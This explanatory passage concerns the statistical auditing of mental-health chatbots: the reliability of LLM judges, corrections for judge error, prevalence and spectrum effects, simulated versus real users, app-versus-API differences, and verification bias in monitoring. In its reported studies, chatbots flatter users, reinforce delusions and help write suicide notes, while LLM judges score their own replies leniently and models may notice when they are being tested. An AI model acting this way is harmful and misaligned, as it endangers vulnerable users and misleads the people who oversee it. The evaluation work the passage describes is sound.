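*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, in which LLMs play users with conditions such as psychosis or depression and try to draw unsafe replies from a chatbot. A judge scores how concerning each reply is, from 1 to 10. To validate it, 27 doctors rated 375 turns, each a user message and the chatbot's reply. One doctor rated 270 of the turns, two doctors rated 97 and three rated eight, for a total of 488 ratings. None of the ten doctors who reported a specialty was a psychiatrist.

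Before calculating correlations, the team subtracted each doctor's average score from that doctor's ratings. Suppose doctor A scores three replies 1, 2 and 6, and a stricter doctor B scores three equally concerning replies 5, 6 and 10. If the judge scores each set 3, 4 and 8, the correlation between its scores and the doctors' six ratings is 0.73. After the subtraction, both doctors' scores become −2, −1 and +3, and the correlation rises to 1.

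Subtracting the averages removes any disagreement about how dangerous the replies are overall, both between doctors and between the doctors and the judge. The comparison then measures only whether they rate the same replies as worse than others. The subtraction can also remove real differences, because a doctor who happened to receive more dangerous replies should have a higher average.

After adjusting for how strictly each rater scored, the correlation was 0.49 between a doctor and the judge and 0.41 between two doctors. Both figures involve single doctors, so this comparison is fairer than one against a consensus. However, the second figure comes from only 104 turns and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.56, so the judge may be no better than another doctor. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.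 That conclusion is fair for ranking replies, but neither correlation is high.

SIM-VAIL mostly needs rankings to compare chatbots, but the team also treated a score of 7 as the point where a conversation became dangerous. The correlation can't show whether doctors would set the same threshold. In a separate check, the judge's scores for whole conversations had an ICC of 0.73 with those of a psychiatrist who had helped to design SIM-VAIL. The paper describes this as absolute agreement, but ICC(3,1), the version it names, normally measures consistency. Like the correlation, it ignores whether one rater is consistently more lenient than the other.

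Judges may also favour their own output. When four of the tested chatbots served as judges, they scored their own replies as less concerning than other judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was rated safest, also judged the single turns. It still did well when GPT-5 played both the user and the judge, although its average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.90.

### One judge, two very different questions

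In *Curbside Chatbots*, agreement between the judge and the human coders depended heavily on the question. Alpha for whether a reply advised against a treatment was 0.84 between the two coders and 0.83 between the judge and the coders. When both coders gave the same answer, the judge matched it 95.5% of the time.

Alpha for whether a reply encouraged the user to consult a professional was only 0.39 between the coders and 0.44 between the judge and the coders. The judge found such encouragement in 85% of the replies, and the coders found it in 74%. Flathers and colleagues had decided to accept the judge if it agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The judge met that standard on both questions, but on this one only because the coders agreed so little.

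The judge and the coders gave the same answer 82% of the time. If the coders' labels are the ground truth, the published percentages imply that the judge caught about 95% of the replies that encouraged a consultation but correctly left unflagged only 44% of those that didn't. A second human coder would have scored about 56% on that second measure, so most of the problem is that the question is ambiguous. For example, "Your doctor can adjust the dose" mentions a professional, but coders could reasonably differ on whether it encourages the user to see one, and a clearer rubric might fix that where a better judge wouldn't.

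### Correcting for a judge's known errors

If clinicians have measured a judge's recall and specificity, evaluators can correct the rate it reports. Suppose the judge flags inappropriate messages. Its flags include the inappropriate messages it caught and the acceptable ones it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

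observed rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% recall and 95% specificity flags 8% of messages, the true rate of inappropriate messages is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%, which is less than half the flagged rate. Out of 1,000 messages, about 35 are inappropriate. The judge flags about 32 of those, along with about 48 of the 965 acceptable ones.

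Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It assumes that:

- the clinicians' labels are right;
- the judge's recall and specificity are the same in the labelled sample as in the full set;
- recall and specificity add up to more than 1, so that the judge does better than chance.

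The sample doesn't need the same proportion of inappropriate messages as the full set, so clinicians can label extra inappropriate messages to measure recall better. But choosing them by the judge's flags biases the recall estimate unless evaluators correct for it. If clinicians labelled all 80 flagged messages in the example and only 80 of the 920 unflagged ones, they would see few of the inappropriate messages the judge missed, and its recall would appear to be 99% instead of 90%. Evaluators can correct for this by weighting each labelled message by the number of messages it represents.

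#### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because recall and specificity are estimates too. Lee and colleagues combine three sources of uncertainty:

standard error = √(A + B + C) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

- A = observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ number of messages the judge rated
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of acceptable messages in the clinicians' sample
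- C = (true rate)² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of inappropriate messages in that sample

They then adjust the interval slightly for small samples. The table shows their method applied to the example, with a judge that rated 10,000 messages, and also includes a test without a judge.

| What the clinicians label | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 inappropriate and 200 acceptable messages, to check the judge | 0% to 6.7% |
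| 50 inappropriate and 2,000 acceptable messages, to check the judge | 2.3% to 4.9% |
| 250 messages chosen at random, with no judge (9 inappropriate) | 1.9% to 6.7% |

When inappropriate messages are rare, B dominates because a small error in specificity greatly changes the expected number of false alarms. Clinicians should therefore spend most of their time on acceptable messages. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work gives a ratio of about eight acceptable messages to each inappropriate one here.

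With 250 labels, the clinicians would have got a better estimate by labeling a random sample and ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues show that this is common when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. Even when recall and specificity are both 95%, a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of random human labels only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. A judge is therefore a poor way to count rare harmful messages, though it is still useful for finding them.

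If many messages come from the same conversation, evaluators can use the cluster bootstrap and resample whole conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resamples scientific papers. For each resample, it also redraws the judge's recall and specificity at random to reflect their uncertainty, then applies the formula.

For ratings on a scale, evaluators can use *prediction-powered inference*. Clinicians and the judge both rate a random sample of the chatbot's messages, and evaluators use the average difference between their ratings to correct the judge's average for the full set. If the judge's average for empathy is 4.7 and its ratings in the sample were on average 0.8 points higher than the clinicians', the corrected average is 3.9. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method can be biased if the share of bad messages in the sample differs from the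 share in the full set.

Corrections are necessary even when agreement is high. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that uncorrected judges often produced statistically significant differences between equally good systems. With ratings on a scale, this risk remained high at an agreement of 0.90 and disappeared only above 0.99. A judge's slight preference for one chatbot's style can cause such a false result, because a judge can rate so many replies that even a tiny bias becomes statistically significant.

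#### When the correction makes things worse

Dividing by recall + specificity − 1 magnifies every error, most of all when the judge is weak. For the consultation question in *Curbside Chatbots*, the divisor is about 0.40. The judge labeled 66% of replies to clinicians and 95% of replies to patients and caregivers as recommending a professional. The corrected rates are 26% and 99%. The 26% is too unstable to rely on, because it would become 35% if the specificity were 50% instead of 44%.

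A judge with very low recall is worse still. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested judges on agents that handle transactions for customers, describes a case in which the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the true rate from its output. In *CounselBench*, the judges that gave every source the lowest toxicity score had the same problem.

Comparing two chatbots adds another risk, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Suppose 5% of each chatbot's messages are inappropriate and the judge's recall is 90% for both, but its specificity is 95% for the first and 92% for the second, because it wrongly flags more of the second's blunt messages. The judge would flag 9.3% of the first chatbot's messages and 12.1% of the second's. If the evaluators measured the judge's accuracy only on the first chatbot and used those figures to correct both rates, they would get 5%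 and 8.4%. The correction would widen the false gap from 2.9 to 3.4 percentage points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which LLM judges graded two models' answers to biology exam questions. The judge's recall + specificity − 1 was 0.09 or 0.18 on one model's answers, depending on the judge, and 0.38 or 0.53 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting the results before using a shared correction. For a mental-health chatbot, that means clinicians also have to label some replies from every chatbot it is compared with, which reduces the time the judge saves.

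## Why results on real users differ from results on a test dataset

CaiTI's therapists labelled the same kinds of decision twice, first on replies they had written themselves and later on replies from the 20 volunteers. The comparison is clearest for the Reasoner that decides whether a user has responded sensibly to a request for more detail. About one in 20 of its flags was wrong on the therapists' examples, compared with three in ten on the volunteers' replies, even though its accuracy had hardly changed.

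### The follow-up check on both sets of replies

| | Therapists' examples | Volunteers' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 593 | 2,120 |
| Invalid replies | 244 | about 99 |
| Caught | 244 | 98 |
| Missed | 0 | 1 |
| False alarms | 13 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 94.9% | 70.0% |
| Recall | 100% | 99.0% |
| Specificity | 96.3% | 97.9% |

Nie and colleagues report percentages and a few counts, from which the other numbers in the table can be calculated. For the volunteers, they report one miss and 42 false alarms. With one miss, a recall of 98.99% means that there were 99 invalid replies, of which 98 were correctly flagged. Adding the 42 false alarms gives 140 flags, and 98 out of 140 is the reported precision of 70%. The total of 43 errors also fits the reported accuracy.

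The 140 flags don't match the number of messages from the Guide, though. Each flag should have led to one, but the paper reports only 107. CaiTI may have sent at most one Guide message per follow-up question. The Reasoner's 2,120 decisions equal the 2,013 follow-up exchanges plus 107, so it seems to have also checked each guided user's second reply. If it rejected 33 of those second replies and CaiTI moved on anyway, the flags would total 140, but this explanation is a guess. If there were only 107 flags and 42 were false alarms, precision would be 61%, so at least one published figure would be wrong.

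A precision of 70% probably bothered the volunteers less than one might expect, because 42 false alarms over 454 sessions means at most about one needless correction every 11 sessions.

### How prevalence changes precision

Precision fell mainly because *prevalence*, the share of replies that are truly invalid, dropped from 41% in the therapists' examples to 4.7% among the volunteers' replies.

Suppose the Reasoner checks N replies. The number of invalid ones is N × prevalence, and it catches a share of them equal to its recall:

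correct flags = N × prevalence × recall

It also wrongly flags some of the valid replies:

false alarms = N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

On the therapists' examples, the Reasoner caught every invalid reply and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. At those error rates it would have caught all 99 of the volunteers' invalid replies and wrongly flagged about 75 of their 2,021 valid ones, for a precision of 57%. The same error rates give very different results at other levels of prevalence:

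| Share of replies that are invalid | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 41% | 95% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 4.7% | 57% |
| 1% | 21% |

The last row matters for anything rarer than an off-topic reply, such as a suicide plan. A detector that looks excellent on a dataset where 40% of messages show risk could be wrong about four in five of the messages it flags when only 1% of messages show risk.

The volunteers' result was 70%, well above 57%, so something else must have improved. Writing the formula in odds separates the two influences:

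odds that a flag is right = odds that a reply is invalid × recall ÷ (1 − specificity)

The odds that a reply is invalid were 14 times lower among the volunteers. The last part of the formula, which medical researchers call the *positive likelihood ratio*, rose from about 27 to 48 because the Reasoner wrongly flagged only 2.1% of the volunteers' valid replies. People often assume this ratio stays the same when they adjust a test result for a new setting, but keeping it at 27 here would have made the prediction 13 points too low.

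### Did fewer invalid replies make the task easier?

Nie and colleagues say that CaiTI's modules did better on the volunteers than on the prepared examples, or about as well. They expected this because the volunteers were less likely to give invalid or illogical replies.

The lower share of invalid replies can't explain the gain in accuracy. Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of invalid and valid replies. Recall was higher than specificity on the therapists' examples, so a lower share of invalid replies should have reduced accuracy slightly, to about 96.4%. Instead, accuracy was 98.0%. Precision also fell less than expected.

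The three stages of CaiTI's therapy exercise are a stronger example. The last column shows the precision the Reasoners would have had among the volunteers if their error rates had been the same as on the therapists' examples.

| Stage | Volunteers' invalid replies | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Precision on the therapists' examples | Predicted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the thought | 32 of 487 | 31 | 2 | 94% | 74% | 63% |
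| Challenge it | 40 of 495 | 39 | 5 | 89% | 71% | 62% |
| Reframe it | 28 of 474 | 26 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Invalid replies were rarer among the volunteers than in the therapists' examples at every stage, yet precision rose at the first two. That can happen only if the positive likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, also rises. Recall had little room to improve, so the gain came from wrongly flagging a smaller share of valid replies. At the first stage, the Reasoner wrongly flagged 3.8% of valid replies in the therapists' examples and 0.4% among the volunteers. At the second stage, it wrongly flagged 5.4% and 1.1%. If all the replies were independent, a drop as large as either of these would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The improvement on follow-up replies is smaller and could more easily be due to chance.

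These counts also seem to leave out 12 rejections. They imply 33, 44 and 26 flags, which match the number of guides, but CaiTI also ended the exercise 12 times after rejecting a third reply. Even if all 12 of those rejections were mistakes, precision would still have risen, to 86% at the first stage and 78% at the second.

So the volunteers' valid replies were probably easier to recognise. Nie and colleagues may be right about the "illogical" part of their explanation, since a valid reply can still be muddled. Practice could also have helped. Nie and colleagues report that the four long-term users talked to CaiTI two or three times a day, but over 24 weeks that would make more than 1,300 sessions, and the whole study had 454. The correct figure is probably two or three times a week, which would make 192 to 288 sessions, or about half of the total. By the second month, these four people would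 have known what kind of answer each stage required.

The therapists may have been able to see the Reasoner's decisions when they labelled the volunteers' replies, which would make the Reasoner seem more accurate on those replies than on the examples they had labelled in advance.

#### The other modules

The Response Analyzer, which sorts each sentence into an area of daily life and scores it, also performed comparably or better on real users. It put 97.6% of the volunteers' sentences in the right area, compared with 96% for the best model on the therapists' examples. It gave 99.4% the right score, up from 95.6%, but the 99.4% covers only 7,989 of the 18,309 sentences. People who are mostly well probably give many answers that score 0, such as "I slept fine", which are hard to misread.

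The written messages show no such gain. The therapists approved 96.6% of the empathic messages and about 95% of the guides for follow-up replies, close to the results on their own examples. In the therapy exercise, the guides did slightly worse with the volunteers, for whom eight of 103 were faulty. On the therapists' examples, GPT-3.5, which the team judged the better model for writing guides, produced one faulty guide out of 65. With so few faulty guides, the difference could be due to chance.

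The difference also has a plausible explanation. The most common fault was mind-reading, where the Guide inferred too much about how a reply connected to earlier ones. The therapists' examples had only one reply per stage, whereas some of the volunteers' guides came after a second failed attempt, when the user was already confused.

### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers have known for decades that a test can have different error rates in different groups. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that studies could misrepresent how a test performs in practice if they included too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

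Results differ because few conditions are simply present or absent. Blood sugar, for example, varies continuously, and doctors diagnose diabetes above a cut-off. A slightly inaccurate meter will rarely misclassify someone far from the cut-off, but it will often misclassify someone close to it. Its error rate in a group therefore depends on what share of the group is close to the cut-off.

Replies to a chatbot vary in much the same way. Suppose the Reasoner wrongly flags 1% of clearly valid replies and 20% of valid but borderline ones. If 14% of valid replies are borderline, it will wrongly flag 3.7% of all valid replies (0.86 × 1% + 0.14 × 20%). If only 6% are borderline, it will wrongly flag 2.1%. These are CaiTI's two false-alarm rates for follow-up replies. The shares of borderline replies are invented, but they show that a change in the mix of replies could explain the whole improvement,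 with no change in the program.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a whole population moving away from the cut-off. As the disease becomes rarer, specificity rises because more of the healthy people are clearly healthy, and sensitivity (recall) falls because more of the sick people are only just past the cut-off. CaiTI's results mostly fit this pattern. Specificity rose wherever it could, and recall fell on follow-up replies and at two of the three therapy stages, though each fall comes from only one or two misses.

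The cases in a test dataset can also be easier to classify than real ones. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary test for bacterial infection, evaluated on 40 hospital patients with an infection and 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, where many people fall between these two groups, they drop to 72% and 92%. A family doctor who adjusted the 97% figures for a prevalence of 10% would expect 78% of positive results to be correct, but only 50% would be.

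A mental-health dataset could be too easy in the same way if half its messages state a suicide plan outright and the rest are about homework. CaiTI's therapists seem to have written unusually tricky valid replies, which made their dataset too hard instead. A score alone doesn't show whether the dataset was too easy or too hard.

One remedy is for test writers to label each case as clear or borderline. Evaluators can then measure the error rate for each kind, estimate from a sample of real conversations how common each kind is, and weight the error rates to match. This takes a little more work than reporting one number, but it would also show a developer whether to worry about clear cases or borderline ones. It can't help with kinds of reply that are missing from the test.

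### Volunteers and patients

CaiTI's logs come from real users but may not represent all real users. People could switch off any of the 37 areas that made them uncomfortable, although the team encouraged them to leave everything on. The areas include self-harm and trouble with the law, so the logs may be missing the hardest conversations. People may also have been more cooperative in the laboratory sessions than they would be at home.

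No user reported a history of serious mental illness when they joined, but two of the four long-term users began with moderate-to-severe anxiety and depression, so "healthy volunteers" doesn't quite describe the group. These two improved to mild levels while also seeing a therapist regularly. Nie and colleagues don't break down the Reasoners' errors by user, which would have been an easy way to check whether the program made more errors with these two.

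The program might make more mistakes with severely depressed users. In the comparison on the therapists' examples, the Llama models had particular trouble with replies that lacked logical consistency or contained distorted thinking, and people with severe depression are more likely to write such replies. Invalid replies would probably also be more common in this group, which would raise precision even while the program made more mistakes. If 20% of replies were invalid, the Reasoner's precision would be 92% with the volunteers' error rates. If it then missed 10% of the invalid replies and wrongly flagged valid ones twice as often, its precision would be 84%, still much better than the 70% in the study. A developer who looked only at precision would think the program had worked well for the sicker group.

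### Short replies and missing facts

Real users often type very little, and some contradict themselves. CaiTI's therapists found 69 inappropriate empathic messages, and more than half followed one of these two kinds of reply: 24 came after very short replies, and 15 came after a follow-up answer that was inconsistent with the user's original one. Therapists who write examples usually include enough detail to illustrate a point, so a prepared dataset is likely to have too few replies like "idk" or "fine i guess".

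Simulated users have the same weakness. Belli and colleagues found that an early version of VERA-MH's simulated users was too direct and forthcoming, and they warn that a model may not capture the shame and stigma of asking for help. An LLM playing a suicidal user has the whole story in its instructions and faces no consequences for disclosing it.

The clinicians in that pilot still rated the artificial users 4.1 out of 5 for realism, but they may have been judging them by how patients talk to therapists. Belli and colleagues point out that people are often blunter with a chatbot and skip the pleasantries, so a simulated user could sound like a patient in a consulting room and not much like a real chatbot user.

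#### Bean and colleagues' trial

The strongest evidence on what happens when ordinary people supply the facts comes from general medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study from the University of Oxford, compared how well LLMs performed alone with how well people performed using them.

The revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the results of a study with ten medical scenarios and 1,298 participants without medical training. Participants had to decide what kind of care a scenario called for and identify conditions that might explain it. Those who used one of three LLMs chose the right kind of care no more often than a control group and were worse at identifying the conditions, although the same models had done well when they handled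 the scenarios alone. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, models of that generation, such as GPT-4o, were getting near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge.

The researchers then read 30 of the conversations. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. Participants also struggled to use the models' suggestions. Bean and colleagues also compared these results with simulated interactions and concluded that neither the simulations nor existing benchmarks predicted the problems that arose with human users.

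Tests that label one message at a time can miss failures caused by what a user leaves out. Suppose a user writes that they can't sleep and feel restless, but doesn't mention that they stopped taking an antidepressant last week. The chatbot suggests a regular bedtime and less coffee. A clinician who reads the exchange has no more information than the chatbot had, and will reasonably label the reply appropriate even though the conversation has failed. A rubric could include whether the chatbot should have asked another question first, but only a person who knows the user's situation can say what that question would have revealed.

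The trial has limits as evidence about mental-health chatbots. The participants were acting out written scenarios, so they may have left out facts that a person with the symptoms would have mentioned. But real users may hide symptoms out of shame, which the participants had no reason to do. Several newer versions of the models have since been released, and one that asks better questions could close part of the gap.

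Medical training doesn't guarantee good use of a model either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to an LLM did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians compared with the usual resources, although the LLM did well by itself.

### Long conversations

A dataset of single replies can't show how a chatbot's behaviour changes over a long conversation. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which an LLM, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3.

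In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 directed the user to outside help about equally often, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did it most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did it little at first and then increasingly often until close to the end. Averaging over the conversation would make the two look the same. GPT-5's pattern is clearly better for a user whose delusion gets stronger as the conversation goes on.

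Twenty turns is still short. Kirgis and colleagues note that many people have far longer sessions, or several in a day. The researchers also used temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next. Their results therefore don't cover chatbots that remember a user's delusions from earlier conversations, and they suspect such memory makes matters worse.

The simulated user also sometimes behaved in ways that no real user would. In one conversation it agreed to call a crisis line, then continued sending messages as it reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital. GPT-5 replied as though these reports were true. It's hard to know how a clinician should label those replies, because the situation could hardly arise with a real user.

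Some evaluators avoid this problem by starting from real conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built DelusionEval, which gives a model a message along with the earlier context from a real user's transcript and tests how it responds. However, the user can't react to the tested model's answer.

### The app and the programming interface

Most evaluators test the model through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one program call the model directly, rather than through the app that the public uses. An API is cheap and lets an evaluator run thousands of conversations overnight. But the app may add its own instructions, filters and memory, and it may switch a sensitive conversation to a different model.

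To test how much the difference between the app and the API matters, Kirgis and colleagues sent the same 14 opening messages to two models through each, producing 56 conversations. Research assistants copied each message into the app by hand. For the API, the team chose the versions that OpenAI described as matching the app's models.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to help about 40 times as often in the app. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app did somewhat worse than the API. Assuming that apps are always a bit safer would therefore not have corrected for the differences.

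Each group had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The two human assistants' grades were also only moderately correlated, at 0.41 for individual behaviours. But the pattern was the same using either assistant's grades or GPT-5's. Grading errors could produce this pattern only if they affected the app and the API differently.

#### The same name, two months later

The team had taken its 14 prompts from Spiral-Bench, a benchmark that first tested GPT-5 in mid-August 2025. It also compared the August results on those prompts with its own API results from early October. GPT-4o's behaviour had barely changed. GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but by October it showed more good than bad, by a similar ratio, even though the API version had the same name. GPT-5 graded the replies on both dates, so a switch from human to automated grading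 can't explain the change.

Companies often update models without announcing it. A clinician's label is still a fair judgement of the reply they read, but the chatbot may no longer produce similar replies. Evaluators should record the model's name and the date of every conversation, and periodically rerun a small fixed set of prompts to check whether the replies have changed. If a model changes during a study, for example in week 10 of 24, pooling all the logs averages the results of two different chatbots.

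### Transluce's evaluation

In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation that tried to address several of these problems together. Transluce tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. LLMs played 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and the simulations produced more than 50,000 conversations and a million messages.

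Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the effect of the others, such as helping with a story about suicide, is less clear.

#### Making the simulated users more realistic

Outsiders usually can't see private conversations, so they have little to base simulated users on. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned chats from a set period and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, without the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real ones, and has released a dataset describing how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health topics.

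This is a sensible compromise between privacy and realism, but it also means that the companies being tested supplied the description of real use. Transluce has published a template of the agreements it signed and disclosed the conditions, so readers can judge how far to trust the arrangement.

More realistic simulated users don't automatically give a better estimate of risk. If the new users hint at risks that the old ones stated plainly, a chatbot may miss more of those risks and score lower. If they ask more everyday questions, the chatbot will have fewer chances to go wrong and will score higher. To measure the effect of realism, an evaluator has to run the same models against the old and new users with the same judge and rubric.

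Realism also affects whether a model can detect that it is being tested. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog lists this as a weakness of written prompts, along with their being narrow and unrepresentative. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) similarly object that published mental-health test sets are small and that it is unknown how their language relates to that of real users. They compare four of these test sets with 20,000 real conversations.

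#### What the evaluation found

Through the API, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce found almost no cases of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide.

Many of the remaining problems arose when users presented a request as a task. Recent models would still help write fiction about suicide when the details suggested that the story was about the user. Transluce found few remaining cases of practical help with preparing for death, and these also tended to involve tasks, such as writing a farewell note. Axios describes most models as too willing to help with such requests, and reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and then write the note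 anyway. Such a reply would get full marks if labellers answered only a single yes-or-no question about whether the chatbot offered help.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with the APIs. Transluce found that, apart from banners that point users to crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. This is much closer to Kirgis and colleagues' result for GPT-5 than to their result for GPT-4o. The banners deserve a separate label because an evaluator who tests only the API never sees them, and one who counts them as part of the reply could record an improvement even when the model's text is the same.

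The comparison with older models needs some care for the same reason. Those models are no longer available in the companies' apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, and it warns that they may have behaved differently for the public. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o while it was still in the app and found it far less harmful there. Testing the old model through the API may therefore explain some of the apparent progress since GPT-4o, but is unlikely to explain most of it, given how large the drop is.

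The 2% to 36% range also doesn't estimate how often real conversations go wrong, because every simulated user was in crisis and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. This design is good for finding faults and comparing models, since each model is tested with the same 157 simulated users. Estimating a rate for the public would require weighting each simulated user's results by how many real users resemble them, the same kind of weighting that CaiTI's borderline replies need.

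## Checking conversations from deployed chatbots

CaiTI's four therapists could label every output of its Reasoners, Guides and Validator because the volunteers produced only 454 sessions. Nobody can do that for ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Serious cases are also rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a clinician would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen messages to find one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

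Hiring more readers would not fully solve the problem. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes.

Most companies use a filter, usually an LLM or a smaller classifier, to pick out worrying conversations for clinicians to read. From these, the clinicians can tell how many of the filter's flags are right, but not how many worrying conversations it missed.

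### Verification bias

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month and 1,000 of the users are at risk. The filter flags 1,500 conversations, and clinicians read only those 1,500.

| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, all read** | 600 | 900 |
| **Unflagged, none read** | 400 | 98,100 |

The clinicians see only the first row, the flagged conversations. The filter flagged all 600 cases they confirm, so its recall appears to be 100% when it is actually 60%. For the same reason, its specificity appears to be 0% instead of 99%, because the filter also flagged all 900 harmless conversations they read. Only the precision, 40%, is correct.

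Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, which arises when a test's result determines who gets checked. A specificity of 0% would look suspicious, but a company is less likely to question perfect recall and may publish only the recall figure.

### Sampling the unflagged conversations

The remedy is to read some unflagged conversations too:

1. Read all the flagged conversations, or a random sample if there are too many.
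2. Draw a random sample of the unflagged ones and mix them in, so that clinicians can't tell which is which.
3. Multiply the number of cases found in each group by the group's size, and divide by the number of conversations read in it.
4. Divide the estimated cases among flagged conversations by the estimated total.

In the example, clinicians might read 2,000 of the 98,500 unflagged conversations and find eight users at risk. Each sampled conversation represents 49.25 unflagged conversations, so the filter missed an estimated 394 cases. Estimated recall is 600 ÷ (600 + 394), or about 60%.

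If the evaluators skipped the weighting in step 3, recall would come out at 600 ÷ 608, or 99%.

An estimate based on eight cases is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 8 in 2,000 runs from 0.17% to 0.79%, which corresponds to about 170 to 775 missed cases and a recall of 44% to 78%. Finding 32 cases in 8,000 unflagged conversations would narrow the recall range to 52% to 69%. If the filter gives scores, evaluators can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are likely to be concentrated, and weighting each band of scores separately. They still need to read some of the lowest-scoring conversations, because a filter that doesn't recognize a slang term for self-harm may not raise the score of a conversation that uses it.

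### When the sample contains no cases

Clinicians often read a random sample and find nothing wrong. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n independent conversations contain no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If clinicians find no cases in 600 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. At that rate, about 1 in 20 samples of 600 conversations would contain no cases.

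Suppose the clinicians in the example had found no missed cases in their 2,000 unflagged conversations. The rate of missed cases could still be as high as 0.15%, or 148 cases among 98,500 conversations, so they could claim only that recall was at least 80%. To show a recall of at least 95%, they would have to read about 9,400 unflagged conversations without finding a case. At 20 minutes each, roughly the pace of the clinicians who rated sessions for Kuhlmeier and colleagues, that would take more than 3,000 hours.

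### Beyond Simulations

The most detailed published audit of this kind is *Beyond Simulations*, in which Stamatis and colleagues studied Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University. The US National Institutes of Health funded both of them, and Slingshot AI also funded one. The paper states that the funders had no role in the analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Slingshot AI employees helped design and carry it out.

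#### The benchmarks

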